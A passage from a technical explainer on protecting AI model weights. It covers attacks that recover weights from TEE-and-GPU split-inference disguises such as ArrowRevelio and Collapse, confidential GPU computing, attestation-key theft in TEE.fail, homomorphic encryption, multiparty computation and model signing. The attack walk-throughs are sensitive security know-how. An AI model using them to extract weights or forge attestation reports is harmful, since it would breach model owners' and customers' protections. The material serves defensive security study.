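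The attacker then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets back (20, 6, 10). Subtracting 1 from the second number gives (20, 5, 10), a multiple of (4, 1, 2), but subtracting 1 from either of the other numbers does not. The reordering must therefore move the first number to the second position. For a larger stock, the attacker collects slightly more than K samples, finds a set of perpendicular directions Q that spans them, and builds the filter

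C = I − QQᵀ

This filter turns every possible mask into zero and leaves most of the signal.

Saini and colleagues recovered the secret order for a layer of Llama 3 8B in about 6.2 minutes, using 14,346 queries. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. A layer of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 took about 100 minutes. The copied 8B model scored the same as the original on a mathematics test and ran 13 times faster because it no longer needed the TEE. A larger stock of masks only made the attack take proportionally longer, and mixing a random subset of them each time did not stop it. Unlike the attacks on DarkneTZ and similar designs, this one needs no public base model.

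The attack targeted a version of TransLinkGuard that Saini and colleagues built themselves. It used stored masks because they judged fresh ones too slow for a language model. The attack does not work on a system that draws fresh masks, but answers would then take three minutes to begin, and few users would wait that long.

Soter and TSQP have a similar weakness in how they check the GPU's work. In both, the TEE mixes the real data with test inputs whose correct answers it already knows. Storing many tests would take too much space, so the TEE keeps ten and sends random combinations of them. An attacker can collect two batches of traffic from unrelated requests and find the directions that both batches share. These must come from the tests, because the real data in the two batches have nothing systematic in common. The attacker can then answer anything within those directions correctly and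 falsify the rest. Slalom's check avoids this because the GPU never sees the secret s.

Saini and colleagues evaluated this bypass in a simulation that used random numbers in place of real network data. Data from an actual network may also share some directions, which could make the tests harder to pick out.

### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

Even without the stored masks, scaling and reordering do little to disguise a fine-tuned model. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats each column of a weight table as a vector. Scaling and reordering leave the vector's direction unchanged and fine-tuning barely alters it, so each disguised column still points in almost the same direction as its counterpart in the public model.

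The ArrowMatch attack compares every disguised column with every public one using cosine similarity and pairs up the closest, which reveals the secret order. The attacker then queries the protected model to label a small dataset, typically less than 1% of the size of the owner's training set, and uses it to work out the columns' lengths. The attack defeated five widely used schemes.

To stop it, they designed ArrowCloak, which changes the directions too. The TEE mixes the private columns in secret proportions to get one vector v, and adds a different multiple of it to each column before reordering them:

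w′ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,  v = Σ kⱼwⱼ

Removing the disguise takes little work. For an input x, the TEE computes x · v once and restores each output as

x · wᵢ = (x · w′ᵢ − qᵢ(x · v)) / pᵢ

The next table shows a layer with three columns. Adding the three private columns gives v = (0, 0, 3).

| Column | Public model | Private model, w | p | q | What the GPU sees, w′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1.1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | 2 | −5 | (4, 2, −13) |
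| 2 | (−1, 0.9, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) | 1 | 4 | (−1, 1, 13) |
| 3 | (−1.1, −2, 1) | (−1, −2, 1) | 3 | −8 | (−3, −6, −21) |

ArrowMatch fails here because all three public columns are most similar to the same disguised column, (−1, 1, 13). In the original tests, ArrowCloak reduced the attack's success to roughly that of a thief who has only the model's answers.

### ArrowRevelio

About a year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak with an attack called ArrowRevelio, described in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. The attack works because ArrowCloak adds the same vector v everywhere. In the example, the disguised columns differ mainly in their third number, which is the direction of v. Singular value decomposition, the calculation that reveals a language model's hidden width from its scores, finds such a dominant direction. The estimate is rough with only three columns, but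 on the layers Liu and colleagues examined in three real models, it was off by at most 0.032 degrees.

The attacker then removes that direction from both the public and the disguised columns, which in the example means ignoring the third number. The disguised columns become (4, 2), (−1, 1) and (−3, −6), and the public columns become (2, 1.1), (−1, 0.9) and (−1.1, −2). Each correct pair now has a cosine similarity above 0.998, and every wrong pair has a negative similarity. A standard algorithm finds the best overall pairing, so the reordering does not help the owner.

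Finally, the attacker estimates how much each column was scaled and how much of v it contains, then reverses both. For the first column, this gives about (2.04, 1.02, 1.00), compared with the true (2, 1, 1). The attacker has recovered the private change from 1.1 to 1 in the second number. The third number comes from the public model, because the mask hides the private value in that direction.

Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and task and recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the correct pairings. They then compared the copies' answers with those of the originals:

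| Model | Task | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, copy | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sentiment of film reviews | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT-B/16 | Photographs in 100 classes | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |

The attack used no queries or training data and took about 11.5 seconds on BERT-base. Copies of two image generators were less exact, keeping the main subject of a picture but changing details such as accessories and backgrounds.

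The attacker needs the exact public model from which the owner started. With a different GPT-2 model, trained separately, only 0.09% of the pairings were right and the copy performed close to chance. If the right starting model is among the candidates, it is not hard to identify, because it produces much clearer pairings. An owner who trained from scratch and never published the starting weights would be safe from this attack.

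### The supposed link to a hard problem

The designers of ArrowCloak had argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors (LWE), a problem about lattices on which many modern encryption schemes rely. In LWE, the attacker sees a random table A and a list b, where

b = As + e (mod q)

The aim is to find the secret s. Without the small random errors e this would be easy, but nobody knows an efficient method once they are there. ArrowCloak's weights satisfy a similar-looking equation:

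W_public = W_disguised · H + (W_public − W_private)

The designers treated the disguised weights as A, the secret transformation H as s, and the changes made by fine-tuning as the errors.

Liu and colleagues found three faults in this argument. A proof of hardness must show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. The designers only rewrote their scheme in the form of LWE, and easy problems can be written in that form too. The equation also stops holding once the designers convert the tables to whole numbers by multiplying each one by a large number Δ and rounding. The product of two tables then contains Δ², while the other terms contain only Δ.

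The third fault is that ArrowCloak's table A and its errors both depend on the private weights, whereas LWE requires A to be chosen uniformly at random and the errors to be independent of it. ArrowCloak's designers had checked only whether the fine-tuning changes followed a bell curve. Liu and colleagues built a model whose changes did, and ArrowRevelio still recovered 99.9% of the pairings. Chiang and colleagues had independently questioned the LWE argument in their July 2026 paper, *MOSAIC*, but did not test an attack.

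### More masks, more work

An obvious fix is to use several mask vectors instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, whose columns mostly have 768 entries. The last column of the table compares the number of extra operations the TEE performs with the number needed to do all the protected multiplications inside it. These figures are not measured times.

| Mask vectors | Pairings recovered | Copy gives the same answer | Extra TEE arithmetic |
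|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

The attacker can still find the secret order with 512 vectors, because 256 directions remain free of masks. But the attacker can't recover the private values in the other 512 directions, just as the third number couldn't be recovered in the small example. Agreement of 48% is no better than guessing, because the task has only two possible answers. However, with 512 vectors the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU, so the owner gains nothing by splitting the model.

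Zhou and colleagues showed in September 2026 that the problem is wider than ArrowCloak. They wrote the disguises of seven schemes, including Soter, TSQP and TransLinkGuard, in one general form:

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

S changes a few scattered weights, L adds a mask built from a few vectors, D rescales the columns and Π reorders them. None of these steps hides the columns' directions completely. Collapse, an attack by Zhou and colleagues, compares several disguised versions of the same table to separate the masks from the weights. Some systems produce these versions by changing their masks regularly, which is meant to keep an attacker from learning any one mask. The attack then finishes the copy with a public base model and at most 1% of the training data. Zhou and colleagues report accurately copying models protected by earlier schemes, in tests on BERT, an image model and two small Qwen models.

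They also propose two disguises, one that mixes columns together and one that alters both rows and columns. Against these, Collapse did about as well as an attacker who sees only the model's answers. However, Zhou and colleagues did not adapt Collapse to the new disguises and do not claim that they are secure in general. ArrowCloak had also stopped the attack it was designed to stop, so the new disguises' resistance to Collapse does not show that they would resist other attacks.

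### Amulet and MirageNet

Amulet, the design by Mao and colleagues, uses dense random matrices, which mix all the columns together. It avoids the cost of removing them by letting each layer undo the mixing of the one before:

W̃ᵢ = Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢQᵢ,  (PXQᵢ₋₁)W̃ᵢ = P(XWᵢ)Qᵢ

The data arrive mixed by Qᵢ₋₁, and the disguised weights undo that mixing and apply Qᵢ. The TEE only has to mask the input at the start and unmask the answer at the end. On a laptop, Amulet was 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than an unprotected GPU, and two to three times faster than TEESlice and TSQP. The classifiers' accuracy did not change. The disguised models take up more space; ResNet-152 grew from 223 MB to 677 MB.

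Its security argument is also much more ambitious. Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the GPU learns nothing about the weights of any layer, but their equations for ReLU layers give reason to doubt this. ReLU has to act on each value separately, so the GPU must first replace the mixing with a reordering. Amulet also hides the values by multiplying them by random positive numbers. This leaves their signs unchanged, so the GPU can at least determine what proportion of the values are negative.

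The matrix that the GPU uses to remove Q looks like a more serious problem. Each of its columns contains the products of every entry in one column of Q⁻¹ with every entry in one column of a random matrix. Suppose these columns are (2, −1) and (0.5, 0.3). The GPU then receives (1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.3). The second pair of numbers is −0.5 times the first, which reveals that the column of Q⁻¹ is a multiple of (2, −1). Amulet's shuffling doesn't hide this ratio because it reorders the columns but not the entries inside them.

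An attacker could repeat this for every column and recover Q⁻¹ except for its order and scale. Doing so at two neighbouring ReLU layers would expose the weights between them, apart from reordering and rescaling that do not affect the model's outputs. This follows from the published equations, not from an experiment. The attacks by the groups of Saini, Liu and Zhou did not target Amulet, and Mao and colleagues tested it mainly by comparing the weights' statistics before and after the disguise.

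Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, make no such proof and rely on experiments. Their method splits each filter W of a convolutional image network into an individual part B and a mixture of shared filters P:

Wᵢ = Bᵢ + Σ αₖPₖ

The GPU applies all the parts, along with some decoys, in a secret order, and the TEE combines the real results. In the paper's tests, the method ran at about 71% of the speed of a basic TEE and GPU system, compared with 56% for an earlier scheme, GroupCover. The method does not yet work on attention layers, so it cannot protect language models.

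Zheng and colleagues compared a thief who uses the disguised weights with one who trains a copy only on the model's answers. Against ShadowNet, the copy made with the disguised weights was 1.95 times as accurate as the one made from answers alone. Against their own method, it was only 0.56 times as accurate. The second result is weaker than it looks, because a thief could do better by ignoring the weights. It shows that the disguise misled this particular attack, but a better attack might not be misled.

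The efficient version of the method uses the same proportions α for every filter in a layer. It therefore subtracts the same mixture from each filter, so the difference between any two individual parts equals the difference between the two original filters. ArrowRevelio exploited a shared component of this kind in ArrowCloak. The decoys and the secret order would make such an attack harder here, but Zheng and colleagues do not report trying it. Their paper is also unfinished, and its abstract still contains a note to fill in the final figure for how much the method reduces overhead.

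Some designers avoid disguises by giving the secure area access to a faster processor. *LLMs in Cloud* describes TZ-LLM, which splits the control software for a device's neural processor so that only a small part runs inside the secure area.

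## Running the whole model on a server whose operator is not trusted

If a server's GPU has its own TEE, the owner can keep the entire model inside protected hardware instead of splitting it. Vendors call this confidential computing. NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU with a TEE, and the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, also has one.

### From the encrypted file to the answer

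The hospital runs the firm's X-ray model on a rented server. The firm encrypts the weights and gives the file to the cloud company, which can copy it but not read it. The cloud company then starts a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software-based computer that shares a physical server with others. If it is an ordinary one, the hypervisor, the program that manages it, can read all its memory. With Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key that never leaves the chip. The processor also records a hash, called the measurement, of the software that the machine starts with.

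Next, the virtual machine has to bring the GPU inside the protected area. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, worked out how the H100 does this, mainly by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's driver, the only open-source part of the system. The driver and the GPU first agree on a secret key. They then exchange data through a staging buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that both can access. Each side encrypts whatever it puts there, because the cloud company can read the buffer.

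A program in the virtual machine then checks that the GPU is genuine. It follows a chain of five certificates from the key that signs the GPU's reports, through an identity key fused into the chip, up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of that root, so a tampered driver cannot substitute another. It also checks with NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the GPU's 64 measurements of firmware and settings with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

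Before the firm releases the key to its weights, its key service sends the virtual machine a random number that has never been used before. The processor signs a report containing this number, the measurement and a new public key, whose private half exists only inside the virtual machine. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report. If the processor's and GPU's reports are both satisfactory, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the new public key, so an operator who intercepts the message cannot decrypt it.

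The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them through the staging buffer to the GPU. Gu and colleagues explain that the H100 does not encrypt its memory. A hardware firewall blocks outside access to most of that memory, and NVIDIA does not defend against attackers who open the chip's package because it considers such attacks impractical. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes the same firewall on Blackwell, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory.

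The hospital's scan arrives over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine, and the answer leaves the same way. If the model needs several Blackwell GPUs, the GPUs also encrypt the data they send to each other.

### Written rules for releasing the key

The firm needs a list of the software that may receive its key. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for such lists. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the format is meant for AI companies whose customers insist on running models on infrastructure they control.

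The manifest identifies the weights, the accepted measurements and the evidence that the hardware must supply. The model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign it. The manifest can also refer to a signed model file, which shows who published the weights. Permission expires unless the virtual machine renews it at set intervals. If it lapses, the machine must stop answering and erase its key. The builder can therefore withdraw a customer's access, provided the software in the virtual machine actually erases the key.

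In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes a public demonstration that used no TEE and loaded no weights. The program fabricated the reports for two requests. The key service released a placeholder key when the report contained the approved measurement, and refused when it contained the measurement of modified software.

Pogorelec adds that the key service and the supposed customer machine ran in a single ordinary Python process. The standard comes with 91 automated tests, which use artificial certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic evidence. Passing them confirms that the code applies its rules correctly. OPAQUE says it has run the full exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but a builder would need to repeat it on its own hardware to be sure.

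Even on real hardware, a matching measurement proves only that the approved software is running. If that software contains a function for exporting the weights, the TEE will run the function like any other.

### Who must still be trusted

| Party | What the firm and the hospital rely on it for |
|---|---|
| Intel or AMD | A processor that isolates the virtual machine and signs only true reports |
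| NVIDIA | The GPU, its firmware, the reference values and the revocation service |
| Author of the software in the virtual machine | A program that leaks neither weights nor scans |
| Custodian | Releasing the key only under the agreed rules |
| Whoever controls the building | Keeping probes away from the server's memory |
| Cloud company | Keeping the service running and, on some multi-GPU servers, routing data between GPUs correctly |

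The hospital must also trust the firm not to have planted a backdoor.

Trusting NVIDIA means trusting a design that outsiders can only partly examine. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two security processors on the H100 produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA's patents and one of its presentations contradict each other.

On the eight-GPU B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, the operator's software divides the GPUs among customers and programs the switches that connect them. A customer can check its own GPUs but receives no signed evidence about that software or the routes it has set. A customer who rents a single GPU does not depend on this software.

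### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX to run the same workloads with and without protection. MiniMax-M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights.

| Workload | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched serving software | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
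| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, 256-token answers | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B on one GPU, unmodified serving software | 34% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The summary gives 1% to 3% for well-configured inference and 30% to 40% for standard setups. The training figure excludes the slowest run, in which a model trained with 8-bit numbers took 24% longer per step.

The slowdown comes almost entirely from communication between the processor and the GPU. The GPU's arithmetic barely slows down, and on a B300, Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8% of normal speed. To produce each round of tokens with the model Qwen3.5-9B, the processor sent the GPU about 185 commands. Encryption added about 12 microseconds to each command, which lengthened a 4.5-millisecond round by about 2.3 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of commands once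 and letting the GPU replay it. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

The large loss with unmodified software comes instead from copying finished tokens back to the processor. Normally, the GPU starts on the next tokens during the copy. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program that issues the GPU's next commands, so the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid removed most of the loss by moving the copying to a separate worker.

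Encrypting the links between GPUs took 10% to 18% of their bandwidth, and software cannot recover that loss. The GPUs exchange most data while processing the prompt, so a long answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. The slowdown for MiniMax-M2.7 therefore rises to 14% when answers are short, and the 1% to 3% range would not apply to a service that mostly gives brief replies.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which makes confidential computing software, and they reported less favorable results. They measured a loss of 13% to 27% on a B300 in typical serving tests with standard software. Changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test. Most of their figures come from single runs.

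*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) comes from Anonym, a Mozilla company, rather than from one of the industry's vendors. On one H100, protection reduced the number of tokens per second by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. (The paper's figures, 17.7% and 21.1%, are higher because they divide by the slower, protected speed.) The first token also arrived 22% to 28% later. The H100 is an older chip, so these results do not contradict the Blackwell ones, but they are probably a better guide for a company that installs standard software without tuning it. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity on similar machines.

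Starting the service can take much longer too, because the weights have to cross the encrypted path to the GPU. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with the default software. Their own loader for confidential mode, which opens several secure channels in parallel, took 8.4 seconds. Asad and Grunseid did not measure start-up or attestation time.

### TEE.fail

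The whole arrangement depends on the key that signs the processor's reports. As Pogorelec notes about the Weight Custody Manifest, a valid signature looks the same whether the hardware or a thief with a stolen key made it. In October 2025 researchers announced that they had stolen such keys from Intel servers with fully up-to-date software, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they did it.

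Researchers built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker record all the data passing between them. Their equipment cost under $1,000, and they used second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An earlier estimate had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000.

The recorded data was all encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer who learns what one encrypted value stands for will recognise it the next time it appears at that address.

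This is enough to steal a signing key. For each signature, the processor picks a secret random number k and uses it in a long calculation. To save time, it first fills a table with precomputed values, then works through k a few bits at a time, looking up one entry for each group of bits. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of each entry, then watched which entries the processor fetched. For example, if it fetched entry 11, the four bits were 1011.

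Someone who knows k can calculate the private key d from a single signature. In the standard signature scheme ECDSA, the signature contains two numbers, r and s, where

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n, and therefore d = (sk − h)/r mod n

Here h is the hash of the signed message and n is a fixed public number. With toy values of n = 23, h = 4, r = 5 and s = 13, an attacker who has learned that k = 3 gets d = (39 − 4)/5 = 7.

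Once they had Intel's key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a report for any computer, including one with no protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different machine as if it came from their own. Two test applications, one a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running entirely outside any TEE. If the X-ray firm's key service received such reports, it would send the model key to a machine whose operator could read everything.

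AMD's chips were vulnerable as well. The company's newest server processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from a probe on the wires. Chuang and colleagues used their probe to extract signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

To carry out the attack, an attacker must be able to open the server, install the interposer and control the server's operating system. Intel's processors need at least eight memory modules to enable TDX, but the interposer can observe only one channel. Chuang and colleagues therefore modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on the right module, forced the processor to fetch it from memory instead of its cache, and controlled the protected program's execution step by step. The attack thus combines the physical access of profile A3 with the software control of A2. A dishonest operator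 has both, and needs to attack only one machine because the stolen key can sign reports for other machines.

Intel and AMD both say that they do not promise protection against such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research does not change the company's earlier statement of this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation. This matches the companies' documentation, which leaves physical security to the data centre, but many customers buy confidential computing so that they do not have to trust the data centre.

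Intel told the researchers that a software update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory. Intel's older TEE for personal computers varied its encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 MB. Intel gave up this stronger encryption so that its server chips could protect up to a terabyte.

### A later attack and the proposed fixes

In May 2026, a second attack removed the need for physical access to the server, at least for one generation of chips. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP.

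AMD derives each chip's signing key from this root secret and the version number of its firmware. In simplified form, the chip hashes the secret once for every version between the current one and 255:

seed₂₅₅ = root secret,  seedᵥ₋₁ = H(seedᵥ)

Firmware version 20 thus receives a value that the chip has hashed 235 times. It can hash that value once more to get version 19's, but it cannot reverse a hash to get version 21's. An attacker who breaks into old firmware should therefore be unable to forge a report that appears to come from a newer, repaired version.

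To get the root secret itself, Shen and Qin first exploited a decryption flaw, disclosed by AMD in 2021, that let them load their own code onto the security processor, a small separate computer inside the chip. The root secret is stored in fuses, tiny components that hold bits permanently. AMD had blocked reading these fuses but had not properly blocked writing to them, and Shen and Qin found two ways to use that gap to recover the secret. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD had already repaired.

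Shen and Qin's attacker needs administrator control of the server and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which a cloud company has. SEV-SNP is supposed to stop this kind of attack, so the exclusion of physical attacks does not cover it. AMD acknowledged the code-loading attack and issued a security notice. Shen and Qin tested only Milan chips, and an owner could reduce the risk by refusing to release keys to that generation.

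Most proposed fixes for the physical attacks aim to prove where a machine is. Sakurai (2026), of the confidential-computing company Acompany, argues in *TEE Anchor* that better memory encryption is unrealistic for 2026 and proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines instead. A data-centre company would issue a signed certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns. The model owner would then check that the identifier in the attestation report matches one of these certificates, which adds about 5 milliseconds. If an attacker presents a certificate with a report from a machine at home, the identifiers do not match. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD gives registered cloud companies special signing keys that identify them.

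These schemes help the firm and the hospital against a stranger running a server outside the data centre, but not against the data-centre company or one of its technicians, because the certificate would then be genuine. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. The owner must therefore still trust whoever controls the building, although confidential computing was supposed to make that unnecessary.

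### Homomorphic encryption

Two kinds of cryptography avoid relying on a chip maker's promises. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 is simple enough to try by hand. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, the user picks a random q and a small random r and computes

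c = pq + 2r + m

To decrypt c, the user divides it by p and checks whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). With p = 101, two encryptions of 1 might be 712 (7·101 + 5) and 407 (4·101 + 3). A server that does not know p can multiply them to get 289,784. Dividing this by 101 leaves a remainder of 15, which is odd, so the product decrypts to 1, matching 1 × 1. The server can also add them to get 1,119, which leaves a remainder of 8 and decrypts to 0. This is correct because the scheme keeps only whether a sum is odd or even, and 1 + 1 is even.

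The remainder grows with each multiplication. If the server multiplies by 407 twice more, the remainder should reach 135, but remainders wrap around at 101, so the user gets 34, which is even, and decrypts the wrong answer. Practical schemes work on the same principle with far larger keys and lattice problems such as LWE. They periodically refresh the encrypted numbers to shrink the accumulated noise, which is slow. The schemes commonly used for neural networks can only add and multiply, so designers have to replace steps such as GELU with polynomial approximations.

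*THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) ran BERT-base this way, and one input took 10.43 minutes on a single GPU. BERT-base is a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights that classifies text but does not write it.

In this setup, the customer encrypts the input and the server holds the weights unencrypted. This suits an owner who runs the server itself, since the owner never sees the customer's data and the customer never sees the weights. But if a cloud company runs the server, it can read the weights. To prevent that, the owner would have to encrypt the weights too, which makes every multiplication require more computation. The owner would also have to decide who holds the decryption key. A customer with the key could decrypt the weights, and an owner with the key could read the customer's data. They could split the key so that decryption needs both of them, but then the owner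 must take part each time the customer wants an answer.

### Secure multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation spreads the work over several computers so that no single computer has access to the weights or the input. Suppose two servers calculate with whole numbers from 0 to 99 and wrap around at 100. The owner can split a weight of 3 into the shares 58 and 45, one for each server. The shares add up to 103, which wraps around to 3. Each share by itself is random, so neither reveals the weight.

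The servers can add shared numbers without talking to each other. Multiplication is harder, because a product of two shared numbers includes terms that combine one server's shares with the other's. A method from 1991 by Donald Beaver solves this with random numbers a and b and their product, which the servers receive in shared form beforehand. To multiply a weight w by an input x, they reveal only w − a and x − b, which look random, and use

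wx = ab + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b)

Each server can compute its share of the right-hand side. But every multiplication needs fresh random numbers and an exchange of messages. Steps that compare numbers, such as ReLU, need many more messages.

*BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combined this approach with homomorphic encryption to run LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. One party holds the weights and the other holds the input, and neither sees the other's data. Generating one token took about 14 minutes on ordinary processors, so an answer of roughly 100 words (130 tokens) would take about 30 hours. PUMA, a 2023 system by Dong and colleagues that spreads the work over three servers, took about 5 minutes per token for the same model.

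| Method | Weights hidden from | Input hidden from | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption, input only | Customer | Owner, who runs the server | Only the customer has the key |
| Homomorphic encryption, input and weights | Cloud company; customer if the key is split | Cloud company; owner if the key is split | The owner helps to decrypt every answer |
| Two-party computation (BumbleBee) | Customer | Owner | Both follow the agreed steps |
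| Three-server computation (PUMA) | Each server | Each server | No two servers pool their shares |

BumbleBee and PUMA assume that every party follows the protocol, even if some try to learn more from what they see. Homomorphic encryption does not by itself show that the server ran the right model. Proving that requires a separate proof of correct inference. None of these systems prevents distillation.

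## Detecting changes to a model's weights

The hospital needs to know that the X-ray model it uses is still the one the firm released. If it has the model file, it can compare the file's hash with that of the released version. If the model runs on someone else's server, the hospital can only send test inputs and look for unexpected answers. A model can also change in memory while it runs, after its file has passed every check.

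### Signed model files

A hash reveals any change to a file, but only if the hospital has the correct hash to compare it with. An attacker who can replace a model on a download site can usually replace the hash published next to it. The attacker can't forge the firm's digital signature, though, as long as the firm keeps its private key secret.

A model usually comes as several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing these files together. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model doesn't change. The hospital checks the signature, hashes its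 own copies of the files and compares those hashes with the ones in the manifest.

The firm can sign the model with a key it already has or with a short-lived certificate from a service called Sigstore. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between training and release, and checking the signature just before loading the model. Buyers must also decide whose signatures to accept, since anyone can sign a file. A thief can delete the signature and sign the copy as their own, although the paper lists protection of intellectual property as a benefit of signing.

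Some large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models, although IBM's *Signature verification* calls this "an experimental feature". HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it too.

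Fewer users check the signatures automatically. NVIDIA's serving software compares checksums automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate step for the customer. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found the same gap on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. Red Hat's tool checks signatures there, but only for the programs an administrator selects.

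Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a model-serving platform for Kubernetes. Hashing a model while it downloads added under 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. Another program with access to the files could still change them after the check, and the check would not run again if only the model server restarted.

A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes deployments that sign the weights but not the templates and settings around them. An attacker can then change the system's behaviour without changing the weights. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would stop the paper's attack, but open model sites rarely do this.

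Finally, signatures depend on mathematics that may turn out to be weak. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company found mathematical weaknesses in some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. It names no algorithm, so publishers cannot tell from it whether model signatures are affected. If they are, an attacker might be able to forge a publisher's signature on an altered model. The companies say the weaknesses do not extend to the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, so publishers could sign their models again using those.

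### Quantized and fine-tuned copies

If the hospital fine-tunes the X-ray model, the firm's signature no longer matches its weights, so the hospital has to sign the new version. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests linking each new signature to the previous one, which gives later users a record of who changed what. They still have to trust each signer's account of the change.

Quantization breaks the match too, but an outsider could in principle repeat the conversion and compare the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) investigated whether this works for GGUF, a popular file format for running quantized language models on one's own computer. It examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face and found that none recorded all the software build details needed to repeat the conversion.

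Small differences in arithmetic are enough to change the file. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product to 5.61 first, the answer is 0.01. If it does both steps before rounding, the answer is 0.0088. A compiler setting controls which method the program uses. Quantization software uses such calculations to choose the scale for each block of weights, so two people who honestly convert the same model can produce different files.

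Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four collections that had disclosed more than most. They could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files in the most common format from the published information alone. After they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact precision of each weight table, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors and five matched on Arm processors. One non-default compiler setting gave identical results on every platform they tested and made the model's predictions only slightly worse, raising perplexity by 0.06%.

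A signature from the company that quantizes a model would show who made the file, but not that it came from the firm's weights. Accepting near matches is also risky. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an attacker could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights at random positions before the changes stood out from ordinary differences between computers. A targeted change escaped their statistical test.

### Fragile and reversible watermarks

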